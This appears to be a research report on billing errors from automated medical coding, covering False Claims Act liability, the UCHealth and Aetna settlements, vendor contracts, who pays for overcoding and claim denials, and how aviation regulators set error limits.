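| Deliberate ignorance | The defendant is aware of a substantial risk and avoids checking | A manager hears that the software overcodes and cancels the audit |
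| Reckless disregard | The defendant is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and submits the claim anyway | A manager reads an audit full of overcoded visits and keeps sending claims without review |

The decision matters for coding because expert coders often disagree about the same note. An honest mistake is still a defence, and a provider accused of overcoding can usually find an expert who would have chosen the higher code. But that expert is little help if the provider's own emails show that its managers thought the code was wrong.

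A provider that loses a False Claims Act case owes three times the government's loss, plus at least $14,308 for each claim at current rates. The court can award double the loss instead of triple if the provider tells the government everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case has begun and before it knows of an investigation. A whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over the lawsuit.

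### Keeping the money after finding the mistake

A provider that makes an honest billing mistake can still break the Act later by knowingly keeping the money. The federal regulation *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments* (eCFR) requires a provider to report and return a Medicare overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, or by the due date of any related cost report if that is later. This applies to any overpayment identified within six years of receipt. Lawyers call knowingly keeping such money a "reverse false claim", according to McDermott's *New Year Brings Material Changes to Medicare Overpayment Rule*.

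The meaning of "identified" changed on 1 January 2025. Until then, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments* (2023), a provider had identified an overpayment if it should have found it through "reasonable diligence". The rule now uses the False Claims Act's definition of knowledge. Ordinary negligence alone no longer starts the 60 days, according to Holtzman Vogel's *CMS's Revised Medicare Overpayment Rule*. A provider that finds one overpayment can suspend the deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith whether the same cause produced others.

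The 180 days suit software, which can repeat one mistake on thousands of claims. But the narrower definition weakens the incentive to look for mistakes at all. Suppose a hospital's software has coded 100,000 Medicare emergency visits a year for three years. The hospital audits 200 of them for $600 and finds 16 overcharges of $50, or $800 in total. If the error rate is the same across all 300,000 visits, the software has overcharged Medicare by $1.2 million, and ignoring such a clear warning would probably count as deliberate ignorance. The audit would then leave the hospital owing $1.2 million, when without it or any other warning the hospital would have owed nothing until somebody else found the errors.

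The table shows how much the provider's liability depends on what it knew. In every row, the provider overbills 1,000 visits by $50 each.

| What the provider knew | What it owes |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody finds the errors | $0 |
| Nothing, until an auditor finds them all | $50,000 |
| It found the errors later and returned the money on time | $50,000 |
| It found the errors later and knowingly kept the money | $150,000 plus penalties |
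| It knew when it sent the claims | At least $14,458,000 |

The number of errors is the same in every case, and so is the harm to Medicare, except for how long it waits for its money. An honest provider that finds its own errors pays $50,000 more than one that never looks for them, which is a good reason for payers to audit providers themselves.

### UCHealth's vital-signs rule

The government applied the Act to automated coding in its case against University of Colorado Health (UCHealth), a non-profit hospital system. The allegations, set out in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, cover claims from ten UCHealth hospitals and hospital groups between 1 November 2017 and 31 March 2021.

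UCHealth's claims were for its hospitals' own costs, not the physicians' fees. Hospitals use the same five emergency codes as physicians but choose between them based on the resources used in the visit. Medicare expects each hospital's coding guidelines to "reasonably relate" those resources to the code levels. UCHealth's billing system also had an automatic rule, which staff sometimes called "frequent monitoring of vital signs". For visits of at least an hour, the system billed 99285, the highest level, whenever staff had checked the patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient spent in the department.

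The Colorado Sun gave the example of a patient who spent three hours in the department and had four checks. On a literal reading of the rule, two checks in a 90-minute visit would have been enough for the top code, so a nurse could have met the requirement by taking a patient's blood pressure on arrival and again before discharge. The rule did not depend on how sick the patient was or what else the hospital did.

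The whistleblower, Timothy Sanders, was a certified coding specialist who handled UCHealth patients' complaints about their bills. According to CBS News Colorado's *UCHealth settles federal fraud case for $23M*, he said he had resolved 64 complaints about level 5 visits in two months and lowered the level every time, to level 2 for seven visits, level 3 for 29 and level 4 for 28. Patients with the most inflated bills were probably the most likely to complain, so these complaints do not show how often the rule was wrong overall. But more than half of the visits fell by at least two levels, which is hard to attribute to ordinary disagreement between coders.

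To show knowledge, the government relied on warnings UCHealth had received while the rule was in use. Many coding employees had complained about the rule, and UCHealth had answered individual patients' complaints without changing it. CMS had also consistently identified UCHealth as a "High Outlier" for its use of 99285. Sanders said the finance chief at the time knew about the overcharging.

UCHealth could have argued that the rule was immaterial because CMS saw that UCHealth billed the top code unusually often and kept paying. That would have been a weak defence, because UCHealth knew the reason for the billing and CMS did not.

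UCHealth settled in November 2024 for $23 million, of which Sanders received $3.91 million, or 17 percent. UCHealth admitted no liability, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. It denied them in a statement reproduced in CPR News' *UCHealth says it will pay $23 million in fraudulent emergency department billing* (2024), and said it had settled to avoid "potentially lengthy and costly litigation".

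### What the settlement did to the break-even

Half of the $23 million was restitution, so UCHealth paid about twice what the government treated as its loss. At double damages, a rule like this is profitable whenever the chance of having to pay is below 50 percent. In the earlier calculation, with triple damages and the full penalty for every claim, the break-even chance for a $50 overpayment was about 0.35 percent.

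The settlement was far below what the statute allows because it effectively left out the penalties. If the average overpayment was $200 (an assumption, since the agreement gives no number of claims), the $11.5 million in overpayments would represent 57,500 claims. Triple damages and today's lowest penalty per claim would then have come to about $857 million, and UCHealth paid less than 3 percent of that. The government had reasons to accept less, since it might have lost at trial and a bill of that size could have closed hospitals that patients needed. Still, other deployers of automation can see that settling costs much less than the statute suggests.

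UCHealth also paid interest, legal fees and the costs of a three-year investigation, which lower its break-even chance. But the settlement covered only Medicare and TRICARE, the health programme for members of the armed forces and their families. If the same rule set the codes for privately insured patients, UCHealth owed the government nothing for their bills.

UCHealth also refused a corporate integrity agreement, so the inspector general's office reserved the right to exclude it from federal programmes, according to HHS-OIG's *UCHealth Agrees To Pay $23M To Resolve Allegations Of Fraudulent Billing* (2024). Exclusion would cost a hospital system far more than $23 million, but the threat is hard to carry out because it would harm the Medicare patients who depend on those hospitals.

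Some settlements under the Act barely allege fraud. The Justice Department's *Illinois Hospital Agrees to Pay $12.5 Million to Settle Allegations* (2023) describes "billing errors" at St. Elizabeth's Hospital in O'Fallon that may have led to overpayments. A whistleblower had alleged that the hospital billed urgent care visits at too high a level. The hospital cooperated and admitted no wrongdoing. A provider may pay millions to avoid a trial over what it knew, so billing errors can carry a large financial risk even when they would not meet the Act's legal standard.

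### Written rules and learned models

UCHealth's rule left unusually clear evidence because it was written down. An investigator could compare it with the official description of code 99285, then search the claims for every visit it had affected. Coders could object to that specific rule, and once they had, managers could hardly say they didn't understand it.

A language model that reads clinical notes has no such rule to inspect. It might choose 99285 too often because of its training data, and it could generate a plausible reason for each code. Its mistakes would also look scattered, because the notes differ. A manager who bought software advertised as more than 95 percent accurate might honestly believe the codes were right. If no human coder sees the claims, nobody in the coding department can complain about them.

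But coding software can also produce evidence that human coders do not. A hospital that submits claims without review when the software is at least 80 percent confident has recorded that it will accept up to a one-in-five chance of error on a claim. If 10,000 automated claims have an average confidence of 92 percent, and the scores are reliable, the hospital's own data imply that about 800 of the claims are wrong. A dashboard may show that the share of level 5 visits jumped in the month the software went live. The hospital's instructions to the model are also written down, and an instruction to choose the highest defensible level would be as easy to read as UCHealth's rule.

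Arnold & Porter's *Beware of Automated or AI-Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024), a law firm's commentary on the UCHealth case, similarly argues that billing data marking a hospital as an outlier could help to prove that it knew its codes were inflated. The firm advises providers to audit their automated tools regularly and deal promptly with staff complaints.

In response to such evidence, a hospital could point out that a confidence score does not show whether an error raises or lowers the bill, and that undercoding is not a false claim for extra money. It could also argue that an 8 percent error rate is a justifiable risk, because the inspector general's reviews in the 1980s found higher error rates in hospitals' own coding. Neither Supreme Court decision sets a percentage at which a known risk becomes unjustifiable.

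Logs that nobody reads are weak evidence of what managers believed. They become much stronger evidence once somebody has warned managers, because a manager who then declines to look at them fits the definition of deliberate ignorance. Learned models probably make it harder for the government to prove knowledge of early errors, but easier to prove knowledge of errors that follow a complaint or a bad audit.

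### Insurers that looked only for missed diagnoses

Medicare Advantage insurers can break the False Claims Act by reporting diagnoses that their members do not have. In March 2026, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over such allegations, according to the Justice Department's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The government alleged that, for payment year 2015, Aetna collected medical records from providers and paid coders to search them for diagnoses to add. According to Bloomberg Government's *Aetna Agrees to $118 Million Settlement in Medicare Fraud Suit* (2026), Aetna submitted the additional diagnoses but allegedly did not withdraw the inaccurate ones.

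The break-even formula predicts this kind of one-sided search. Suppose coders review 1,000 records and find 80 diagnoses the insurer missed and 50 it reported without support, each worth $3,000 a year. Correcting both kinds of error brings in $90,000, while correcting only the omissions brings in $240,000. But the insurer then has a list of its unsupported diagnoses, so the 60-day rule or the Act can apply to the money it keeps for them.

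Other allegations against Aetna covered 2018 to 2023 and concerned morbid obesity diagnoses that did not match patients' recorded body mass index (HMP Global Learning Network, 2026). A simple program could compare the two, so an insurer would struggle to argue that such errors were too expensive to prevent. Aetna, like UCHealth, refused the integrity obligations that the inspector general wanted (HHS-OIG, *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve Allegations*).

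Aetna's $117.7 million settlement is small compared with what the government pays Medicare Advantage insurers, which the Justice Department puts at more than $530 billion a year, according to BenefitsPRO's *Aetna to pay $117.7M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations* (2026). At that rate, the insurers together receive $117.7 million in about two hours. Delay also reduces what a penalty costs an insurer. If an insurer repays double its gain eleven years later, without interest, and money earns 4 percent a year, the repayment is worth only 1.3 times the original gain. The chance of getting caught at which the insurer breaks even then rises from 50 percent, with immediate repayment, to 77 percent.

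Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare in May 2026 for allegedly defrauding MassHealth, the state's Medicaid programme, of $100 million, according to the American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026). The association represents hospitals accused of upcoding and cites the suit as evidence that insurers do it too. The allegations remain unproven.

CMS can also reduce overcoding by insurers if it stops paying for the diagnoses most open to abuse. For 2027 it proposed to ignore diagnoses that have no link to medical care, according to Healthcare Dive, and its actuaries expected the change to save more than $7 billion that year. Under such a rule, an insurer would gain nothing by searching old records for extra diagnoses, and nobody would need to prove what the insurer knew.

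### When the software vendor is liable

A vendor that never sends a bill can still be liable, because the False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a false claim. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sells electronic health records software, paid $155 million to settle federal allegations that it had misrepresented what its software could do. The government argued that customers who relied on the software submitted false claims for incentive payments. In December 2024 Independent Health, an insurer in New York state, agreed to pay up to $98 million over the work of its subsidiary DxID, which searched medical records for diagnoses to add. The government alleged that the records did not support many of these diagnoses.

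Neither case concerned software that assigned codes on its own. With such software, the hospital has the clinical notes but may not know how the model chooses codes. The vendor knows the model and may see the same pattern at dozens of hospitals, but often doesn't know whether a particular patient had the coded condition. Each could honestly say that it lacked the information to see the problem.

A vendor would be in a weaker position if its own tests showed overcoding and it kept selling the product, or if a customer reported the problem and the vendor left the software unchanged for everyone else. A hospital can protect itself and Medicare with a contract that requires each side to share the errors it finds. Some may avoid such a clause because it would also give both sides knowledge of the errors.

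### How likely a case is

No one has published the probability that a provider that knowingly overcodes will face a case, so any estimate has to start from totals. According to Justice Department figures cited by CPR News, the department's Health Care Fraud Unit has charged more than 5,400 defendants since 2007 over more than $27 billion in billing. That is about 320 defendants and $1.6 billion a year. The unit brings criminal cases, so these totals don't include civil settlements like UCHealth's.

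*Healthcare fraud recoveries top $5.5 billion despite enforcement slowdown* (Miller, 2026) describes a mid-2026 government report that showed recoveries of more than $5.5 billion. If this was one year's money, all of it from Medicare, and the government always collected double its loss, it caught about $2.75 billion in false payments. Double damages remove the profit only if the government catches at least half of all false payments, so for them to do that here, the true total could be no more than about $5.5 billion a year.

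| Share of Medicare's $56.7 billion in improper payments that was knowingly false (assumed) | Knowingly false payments | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.8 billion | 97% |
| 10% | $5.7 billion | 49% |
| 25% | $14.2 billion | 19% |
| 50% | $28.4 billion | 10% |

On these assumptions, overcoding on purpose loses money on average only if less than about a tenth of improper payments are knowingly false. The real threshold could be lower, because the table may overstate the share of fraud caught. Some of the recoveries came from other programmes, and some fraud has perfect paperwork and never counts as an improper payment. The threshold could also be higher, because the table leaves out criminal penalties and exclusion, which also deter people.

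The average chance of being caught also doesn't show how cases start. Whistleblowers sued both UCHealth and St. Elizabeth's, and CMS's outlier reports alone had not stopped UCHealth's rule. Suppose that each employee who knows about a false coding rule has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in any year. If 20 coders know, the chance that at least one reports it within three years is 70 percent. If the hospital replaces the coders with software and only two people know, the chance falls to 11 percent. If the rule breaks even when that chance is 50 percent, it would lose money in the first hospital and make money in the second. Autonomous coding could therefore make overcoding more profitable even if the law and the error rate stayed the same.

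### The proposals of November 2026

CMS issued a broad set of anti-fraud proposals on 16 November 2026. They would require providers to report and return identified overpayments promptly, and would tighten checks on who may enrol (HomeCare, *CMS CRUSH Proposed Rule Aims to Further Target Fraud Across Medicare, Medicaid*, 2026). Medicare Advantage and drug plans would also have to report providers they suspect of fraud (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026). That could bring in many more reports, but it would also give insurers that already dispute hospitals' coding a new way to pressure them. CMS expects the package to save nearly $90 billion over ten years.

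The largest change for coding may be CMS's proposed revision of its audits of the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers report. CMS estimates that the revised audits could collect about $9 billion in overpayments for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That is about 76 times Aetna's settlement and nearly half of the government's $19.07 billion estimate of improper payments to the plans in fiscal 2024. Unlike the Act, the audits do not require proof of knowledge. CMS is accepting comments on the proposal until 19 January 2027. A court struck down its previous attempt to extrapolate from these audits.

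CMS is also relying more on removing providers from Medicare, which it can do without proving a false claim in court. Its reported savings from work against fraud and improper payments rose from $26.3 billion in fiscal 2024, when expelling or deactivating providers was the largest source, to $41.9 billion in fiscal 2025. A separate rule reported in early November widened its power to revoke billing privileges, including when a provider's parent company breaks federal rules (LaPointe, 2026, *New CMS rule ties Medicare billing privileges to owner conduct*). The law firm Dorsey warned that a CMS proposal from July could bring harsh consequences even for clerical mistakes. If a clinic could lose its Medicare income over a clerical mistake, it would have reason to spend far more on preventing such mistakes than they cost anyone else.

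## Who ends up paying for billing errors

Refunds, fines and settlements cover only the errors that somebody finds, and the people who pay for the others usually had no say in how accurate the software should be.

### A visit billed one level too high

Suppose the woman with abdominal pain has health insurance through her job, and her physicians bill 99284 for a visit whose note supports 99283. According to the Advisory Board, an insurer that pays for a visit one level lower pays about $50 less on average, so this example assumes a $50 overcharge.

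How much of that she pays depends on her plan. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* found that 88 percent of covered workers have an annual deductible, the amount a patient pays before the plan covers most services. The deductible averages $1,955 for one person. After that, patients who owe a percentage of each bill pay 20 percent on average for a doctor's visit.

| Her care that year | Her extra cost | Her plan's extra cost |
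|---|---|---|
| Too little to meet the deductible | $50 | $0 |
| Enough to meet the deductible, before or after this visit | $10 | $40 |
| Enough to reach the plan's annual limit on her costs | $0 | $50 |

In the second row, a patient who hasn't yet met her deductible pays the full $50 at first. But the overcharge uses up her deductible sooner, which saves her $40 on later care. People who see a doctor once or twice a year bear the full cost.

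The hospital also bills for the visit, usually for more than the physician does. Patients in large employers' plans paid an average of $646 for an emergency visit in 2019, according to KFF's *Emergency Department Visits Exceed Affordability Threshold For Many Consumers With Private Insurance*. MDedge's *Even with insurance, EDs can cost a bundle* reports that the amount ranged from $205 for the least complex visits to $840 for the most complex. Those totals include scans and procedures, so a wrong code adds much less than the $635 difference. But more than a third of American adults could not cover a $400 medical bill without borrowing, so even part of that difference could put some patients in debt.

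### From the health plan to wages and taxes

The plan's $40 usually comes from an employer rather than an insurance company. KFF reports that 71 percent of covered workers are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays for care and usually hires an insurer to run the plan. The company that decides whether to question a code is therefore often spending the employer's money.

Employers recover part of the cost from their workers. Covered workers pay on average 18 percent of the premium for single coverage and 27 percent for family coverage, so at those shares they would pay $7 to $11 of the $40. Employers often raise the workers' share. In 2026, 44 percent of large firms told KFF that they had responded to higher projected costs by increasing the share of premiums that workers pay, and 21 percent had raised deductibles or similar charges.

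The rest can reduce pay or employment. Brot, Cooper and colleagues measured this in *Who Pays for Rising Health Care Prices?* (2026) by studying hospital mergers, some of which raise prices. Because employers differ in how much their workers use the merging hospitals, the study used insurance claims and tax records to compare employers outside health care with more and less exposure to the price rises.

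Premiums rose by almost $1 for every $1 increase in health spending. For every $1 of hospital revenue from a merger's price increase, payroll at other employers fell by $1.69 (95 percent confidence interval $0.49 to $2.88). Payroll can fall by more than the added cost because employers cut jobs, and each lost job removes a whole salary. Brot and colleagues found the losses among workers earning $20,000 to $100,000 a year. A premium is about the same for a cleaner as for an executive, so an increase raises the cost of employing the cleaner by a larger percentage.

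If overcoding affected payroll as much as price increases from mergers do, $1 million in unsupported charges to local employers' plans would cut payroll by about $1.7 million, but nobody has tested that directly. An employer wouldn't notice one $50 mistake, whereas a merger raises prices for years. The closest parallel is a lasting shift in coding, such as the one that added about 4 percent to large employers' spending on office and emergency visits between 2011 and 2021, according to *Outpatient Visits Are Growing More Complex* (Schwartz, Claxton and colleagues, 2023). With either a merger or a coding shift, an employer would pay more for the same care. Some of the higher codes were probably correct, but the higher premiums could lead to job losses either way.

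Taxpayers also pay part of the cost of private coverage, because employers' premium payments are exempt from income tax. If an employer spends $40 more on premiums and $40 less on wages, a government that taxes those wages at 30 percent loses $12 in tax revenue.

For a Medicare patient, the overcharge is $48.77. Medicare pays $39.02 of it, and the patient owes the other $9.75 if she has no supplementary insurance. Enrollees' premiums cover about a quarter of the costs of this part of Medicare, so taxpayers pay about $29 of Medicare's share.

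The physicians' group still has the $50, and some of it probably becomes pay for people who work in health care. Brot and colleagues found a small, statistically insignificant rise in health workers' incomes in counties where prices rose, but labour income across those counties still fell.

### A treatment the insurer wrongly refuses

When an insurer refuses approval before treatment, the patient can pay, appeal or go without. If the insurer refuses to pay after treatment, the dispute is over who pays for the care.

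The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* describes a 2025 survey that included 4,589 privately insured adults. About one in five said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member.

| What people reported | Refused before treatment | Refused after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Care was delayed | 41% | 30% |
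| A health problem got worse | 28% | 20% |
| The household spent more money | 30% | Nearly 70% |

Among people whose claims were denied after treatment, 43 percent said they were still paying off the resulting debt. The survey relied on patients' own accounts and did not establish whether the denials were wrong. Some denied treatments may have been useless, and a health problem can get worse for reasons other than a denial.

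Many patients never hear about a refused claim. Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues report in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* that a physician in the insurer's network has usually signed a contract that forbids billing the patient for amounts the insurer has not authorised. The physician then has to resubmit the claim or absorb the loss. The people in the Commonwealth Fund's survey probably received a bill because their plan excluded the service or the provider was outside the network.

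Dunn and colleagues followed the billing for 90 million visits between 2013 and 2015. Insurers refused at least part of the first claim for 24 percent of Medicaid visits, 6.7 percent of Medicare visits and 4.1 percent of commercially insured visits. Physicians recovered about a quarter of the money Medicaid refused and about 39 percent of the money Medicare and commercial insurers refused. Billing problems cost physicians 17.6 percent of a typical Medicaid visit's value, compared with 2.4 percent for commercial insurance, including both lost revenue and the work of resubmitting claims.

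Poorer patients lose access to care when billing costs lead physicians to stop treating them. Dunn and colleagues followed physicians who moved between states, and medical groups with clinics in more than one state. When billing costs were about 10 percentage points higher, physicians who moved were 0.8 points less likely to accept Medicaid patients, and physicians in the multi-state groups were 1.5 points less likely. Some of the refusals to pay claims were surely justified, but the effect on access is the same either way.

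### The work of getting paid

Premier's *Claims Adjudication Costs Providers $25.7 Billion* reports that hospitals spent an average of $57.23 to contest a refused claim in 2023, up from $43.84 a year earlier. Labour made up 90 percent of the cost. At that cost, a hospital that wins 70 percent of the time, the rate in Premier's survey, loses money on average when it contests a claim worth less than about $82. It would lose money contesting a $50 cut even if it were certain to win.

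Premier, an alliance of hospitals, sells software for this work. Its $25.7 billion total assumes that insurers refuse 15 percent of the country's three billion annual claims and that providers spend $57.23 on each refused claim. Dunn and colleagues found refusals in 7 percent of visits, and physicians resubmitted no more than about 60 percent of the refused claims. Those rates would reduce the total to roughly $7 billion. They come from older data on physicians, not hospitals, so the true total could be much higher.

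Small practices are more likely to let a reduced payment stand. Downcoding typically costs a practice $15 to $75 a claim, Hardy writes, and many practices don't appeal because an appeal costs more than that. Some insurers also record the cut as an ordinary contractual adjustment, so a practice that doesn't compare each payment with its contract may never notice. LUGPA's *New Joint Survey Shows Escalating Insurer Downcoding Threatening Independent Specialty Practices* (March 2026) describes a practice that reviewed 100 of its downcoded charts and judged that 98 had been coded correctly. LUGPA represents urology practices, and one practice's opinion of its own coding is weak evidence of how often insurers are wrong. The survey also found that some practices are considering leaving insurers' networks, which would leave patients with fewer doctors to choose from.

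Requests for approval before treatment take up more time than contested claims. In December 2025 the American Medical Association surveyed 1,000 physicians, who reported 40 requests and 13 hours of work per physician each week, including staff time. That is about 20 minutes a request, and a practice with five physicians would need more than one and a half full-time employees to do the work. Fifty-nine percent said they don't appeal refusals because they expect to lose, based on past experience, and 52 percent cited a lack of staff time, according to Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026).

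The same survey is often cited for claims about patient harm. In it, 26 percent of physicians said that prior authorisation had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients, and 79 percent said that patients sometimes abandon treatment because of it. The first figure is easy to misread because it counts physicians who have seen even one such event. A physician who handles 40 requests a week for ten years handles about 20,000. If 26 percent of such physicians had seen at least one event, the rate would be about one event per 66,000 requests. Physicians may also miss some harm, since patients who give up on treatment may not come back.

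When a self-funded plan wrongly refuses a claim, the employer saves the money, and in time the patient's colleagues may pay slightly lower premiums. If the plan saved $1,000 and passed it all on to 500 colleagues, each would save $2, while one patient or physician would lose the full $1,000. When a visit is overcoded, one provider gains and much of the cost is spread across many people.

### Diagnoses that patients never had

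A false diagnosis can harm a patient even if it doesn't change the bill. Suppose a woman tells her physician that her mother has diabetes, and the scribe software lists diabetes among her own conditions. The visit code stays the same, so an audit of payments might miss the mistake. A later doctor might hesitate to give her steroids, which raise blood sugar, or might spend time and money on tests she doesn't need.

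The mistake could also make her life or disability insurance more expensive. Insurers that sell these policies can generally ask for medical records and set their prices accordingly, although American law stops health insurers from charging individuals more for conditions they already have. If a false diabetes diagnosis raised her life insurance premium by $300 a year for 20 years, she would pay an extra $6,000, even though the provider gained nothing from the error.

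Her employer could pay more too. KFF reports that 38 percent of covered workers at smaller firms are in "level-funded" plans, which combine an employer's own funding with insurance against large bills. Unlike ordinary insured plans, these may be priced based on workers' health, so a few false diagnoses could make coverage more expensive for a firm of 20 people.

Nobody knows how often any of this happens. GAO says inaccurate notes and codes may harm patients, but gives no cases or rate. The Blue Cross plan's audit of anaemia codes is the best evidence that false diagnoses are common in some places, but Wennberg and colleagues, who reported the audit, did not examine whether the diagnosis later affected the women. Researchers could find out by tracing patients whose diagnoses auditors had rejected and checking their later prescriptions, tests and insurance applications.

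Errors in the clinical note are probably more dangerous than errors on the claim, because other doctors read the note and may copy from it. Federal privacy rules let patients ask a provider to correct a record, but the provider can refuse if it believes the record is accurate. If it agrees to the change, it must make reasonable efforts to inform others who rely on the wrong version. But a patient has to notice the mistake first, and few people read their own charts closely.

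### Who gets the savings

Some of the benefits of automation also reach patients. In one study cited by GAO, scribes cut documentation time by 20 percent, or two minutes per appointment. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* reports that The Permanente Medical Group saved 15,000 hours over 2.5 million uses in a year, which is only about 22 seconds per use. Physicians say they can look at the patient instead of the keyboard. A fuller note can help the next doctor if it is accurate, because a real condition missing from the record can be as dangerous as a false one.

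When software corrects an undercoded visit, the patient and the plan still pay $50 more, but they owe it because the provider had been paid less than the agreed price for the work. Patients can't tell from the bill whether the increase is a correction or an overcharge, and employers' premiums rise by the same amount either way.

Lower administrative costs help patients only if providers cut their prices, or at least raise them more slowly. Competition might force them to, but Brot and colleagues note that about 5,000 American hospitals had more than 1,000 mergers between 2000 and 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission took action against only 13. In markets with one or two hospital systems, the hospitals can probably keep most of the savings.

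Medicaid patients are the people most clearly able to benefit. More physicians would accept Medicaid if software cut their billing costs as much as moving to a state with easier billing does. Dunn and colleagues calculated that a Medicaid programme could cut fees by 10 percent without losing physicians if it also refused 20 percent fewer claims, saving an average of $10 a visit. Automated billing might also reduce refusals by helping physicians send claims with fewer errors, provided that Medicaid's contractors didn't respond by refusing more of them.

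### What vendor contracts cover

When a hospital's software makes an error, the hospital's contract with the vendor determines whether the vendor pays any of the cost. Vendors advertise their accuracy rates and the revenue their products add, but they seldom publish their contracts, and GAO's briefing does not cover liability. It is therefore unknown how many coding and scribe vendors guarantee accuracy or compensate customers for wrong codes.

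In business software contracts, vendors commonly promise that the product will work as its documentation describes, not that its results will be correct. The contracts often make the customer responsible for checking the output, exclude indirect losses, and limit the vendor's total liability to the fees paid over some period, such as a year. A vendor may agree to cover patent or copyright lawsuits but not an overpayment demand from Medicare.

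The hospital in the earlier example had to repay $1.2 million because its software overcharged by $50 on 8,000 of its 100,000 claims a year. If the hospital pays the vendor $1 a claim and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the vendor owes at most $100,000. The vendor may owe nothing for the overcharges themselves, because the hospital is only returning money that it should never have received. The hospital's real losses are the cost of the investigation, lawyers and any penalties. The patients who overpaid have no contract with the vendor.

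The way the vendor charges also matters.

| Pricing | What the vendor earns in a year on the 8,000 overcoded claims |
|---|---|
| Fixed subscription | Nothing extra |
| $1 per claim | $8,000, the same as for correct claims |
| 10 percent of added revenue | $40,000 |

A vendor with a fixed fee has no direct reason to overcode, although overcoding may make a customer that wants more revenue more likely to renew. A vendor that takes a share of added revenue makes money on each overcharge. If its contract requires it to return that share only after the payer recovers the money, it keeps its profit on every overcharge nobody finds. There is no public count of how many coding vendors use each kind of fee.

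### Who could prevent the errors most cheaply

Calabresi's principle points to a different party for each kind of error.

| Error | Who could prevent it most cheaply | What that party usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| False statement in a scribe's note | The clinician who signs it | Little, unless the patient is harmed and sues |
| Same wrong code at many hospitals | The software vendor | A capped sum, or lost customers |
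| Correct code that an insurer lowers | The insurer, by reading the record | The money it owed, if the provider appeals |
| Refusal over a misspelled name | The provider | The cost of resubmitting, or the whole claim |

The last row is the only one where the party that could prevent the error most cheaply usually pays for it. Premier says that leading insurers cite small clerical mistakes as their main reason for denying claims for treatment they had already approved. A simple program can check a name or date of birth before the claim goes out, and the provider that buys the program keeps the benefit.

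Clinicians are less able to prevent errors than the table suggests. Only they know what happened in the room, and checking the list of diagnoses might take one of the two minutes that a scribe saves. But if the health system schedules more patients into the saved time, clinicians lose the minute they need for checking.

The vendor can fix a fault that affects many hospitals far more cheaply than anyone else can. Suppose 50 hospitals use the software from the example above, and each sends out 8,000 wrong claims a year. Reviewing all their claims at $3 each would cost the hospitals $15 million a year and still miss some errors. The vendor could repair the software for $200,000, or 50 cents for each of the first year's 400,000 errors. Even with liability capped at $100,000 a customer, the vendor risks paying up to $5 million, so the repair would be worthwhile if the hospitals complained.

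Hospitals will complain to their software vendor about undercoding because it costs them money. A hospital that earns $50 from each overcoded claim has no financial reason to report the error unless it fears an audit. The vendor would then learn mostly about undercoding, and its good-faith fixes would push the software towards higher bills. Vendors' records of customer complaints would show whether this happens.

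## How error limits are set in aviation, medical devices and benefit systems

No regulator approves a hospital's coding software, or its error rate, before the hospital starts using it. Aircraft manufacturers and the makers of some medical software do need approval, and must meet limits that depend partly on how badly an error could hurt someone. Governments that automate their own benefit systems usually face no such check.

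### One failure in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American passenger aircraft, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. Engineers first work out how a failure would affect the people on board, and the severity of that effect determines how often the failure may happen.

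| Class of failure | Worst expected effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries, much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
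| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the guidance, doesn't require entertainment screens to work as intended if their failure doesn't affect safety. An airline can therefore set its own limit for broken screens, presumably by weighing the cost of repairs against passengers' annoyance.

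The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to do better than that, so all catastrophic system failures together had to stay below one in 10 million. Checking that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

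(1 / 1,000,000) × 0.1 / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. The number was based on the accident record of the time and a round guess, not on how many deaths passengers would accept. If every aircraft only just met the combined limit, a world fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have five such accidents annually. The FAA states that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

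The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a low probability estimate is not enough for approval. It also accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on controls over software development that become stricter as the possible harm increases.

Crash investigations also lead to changes in the rules. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California, killing all 88 people on board. Federal investigators traced the crash to a badly lubricated part in the tail. The 2024 rule addresses their recommendations and others from 1999, so changing the rules this way can take 25 years.

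The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the process can fail. Its MCAS software could push the nose down based on data from one faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had classed an unintended activation as "major" because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. A major failure is allowed 10,000 times as often as a "catastrophic" one, and the ban on designs in which a single fault can cause the failure doesn't apply to it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Congress responded with a law in 2020, and new FAA guidance asks manufacturers to document failures and pilots' response times more clearly.

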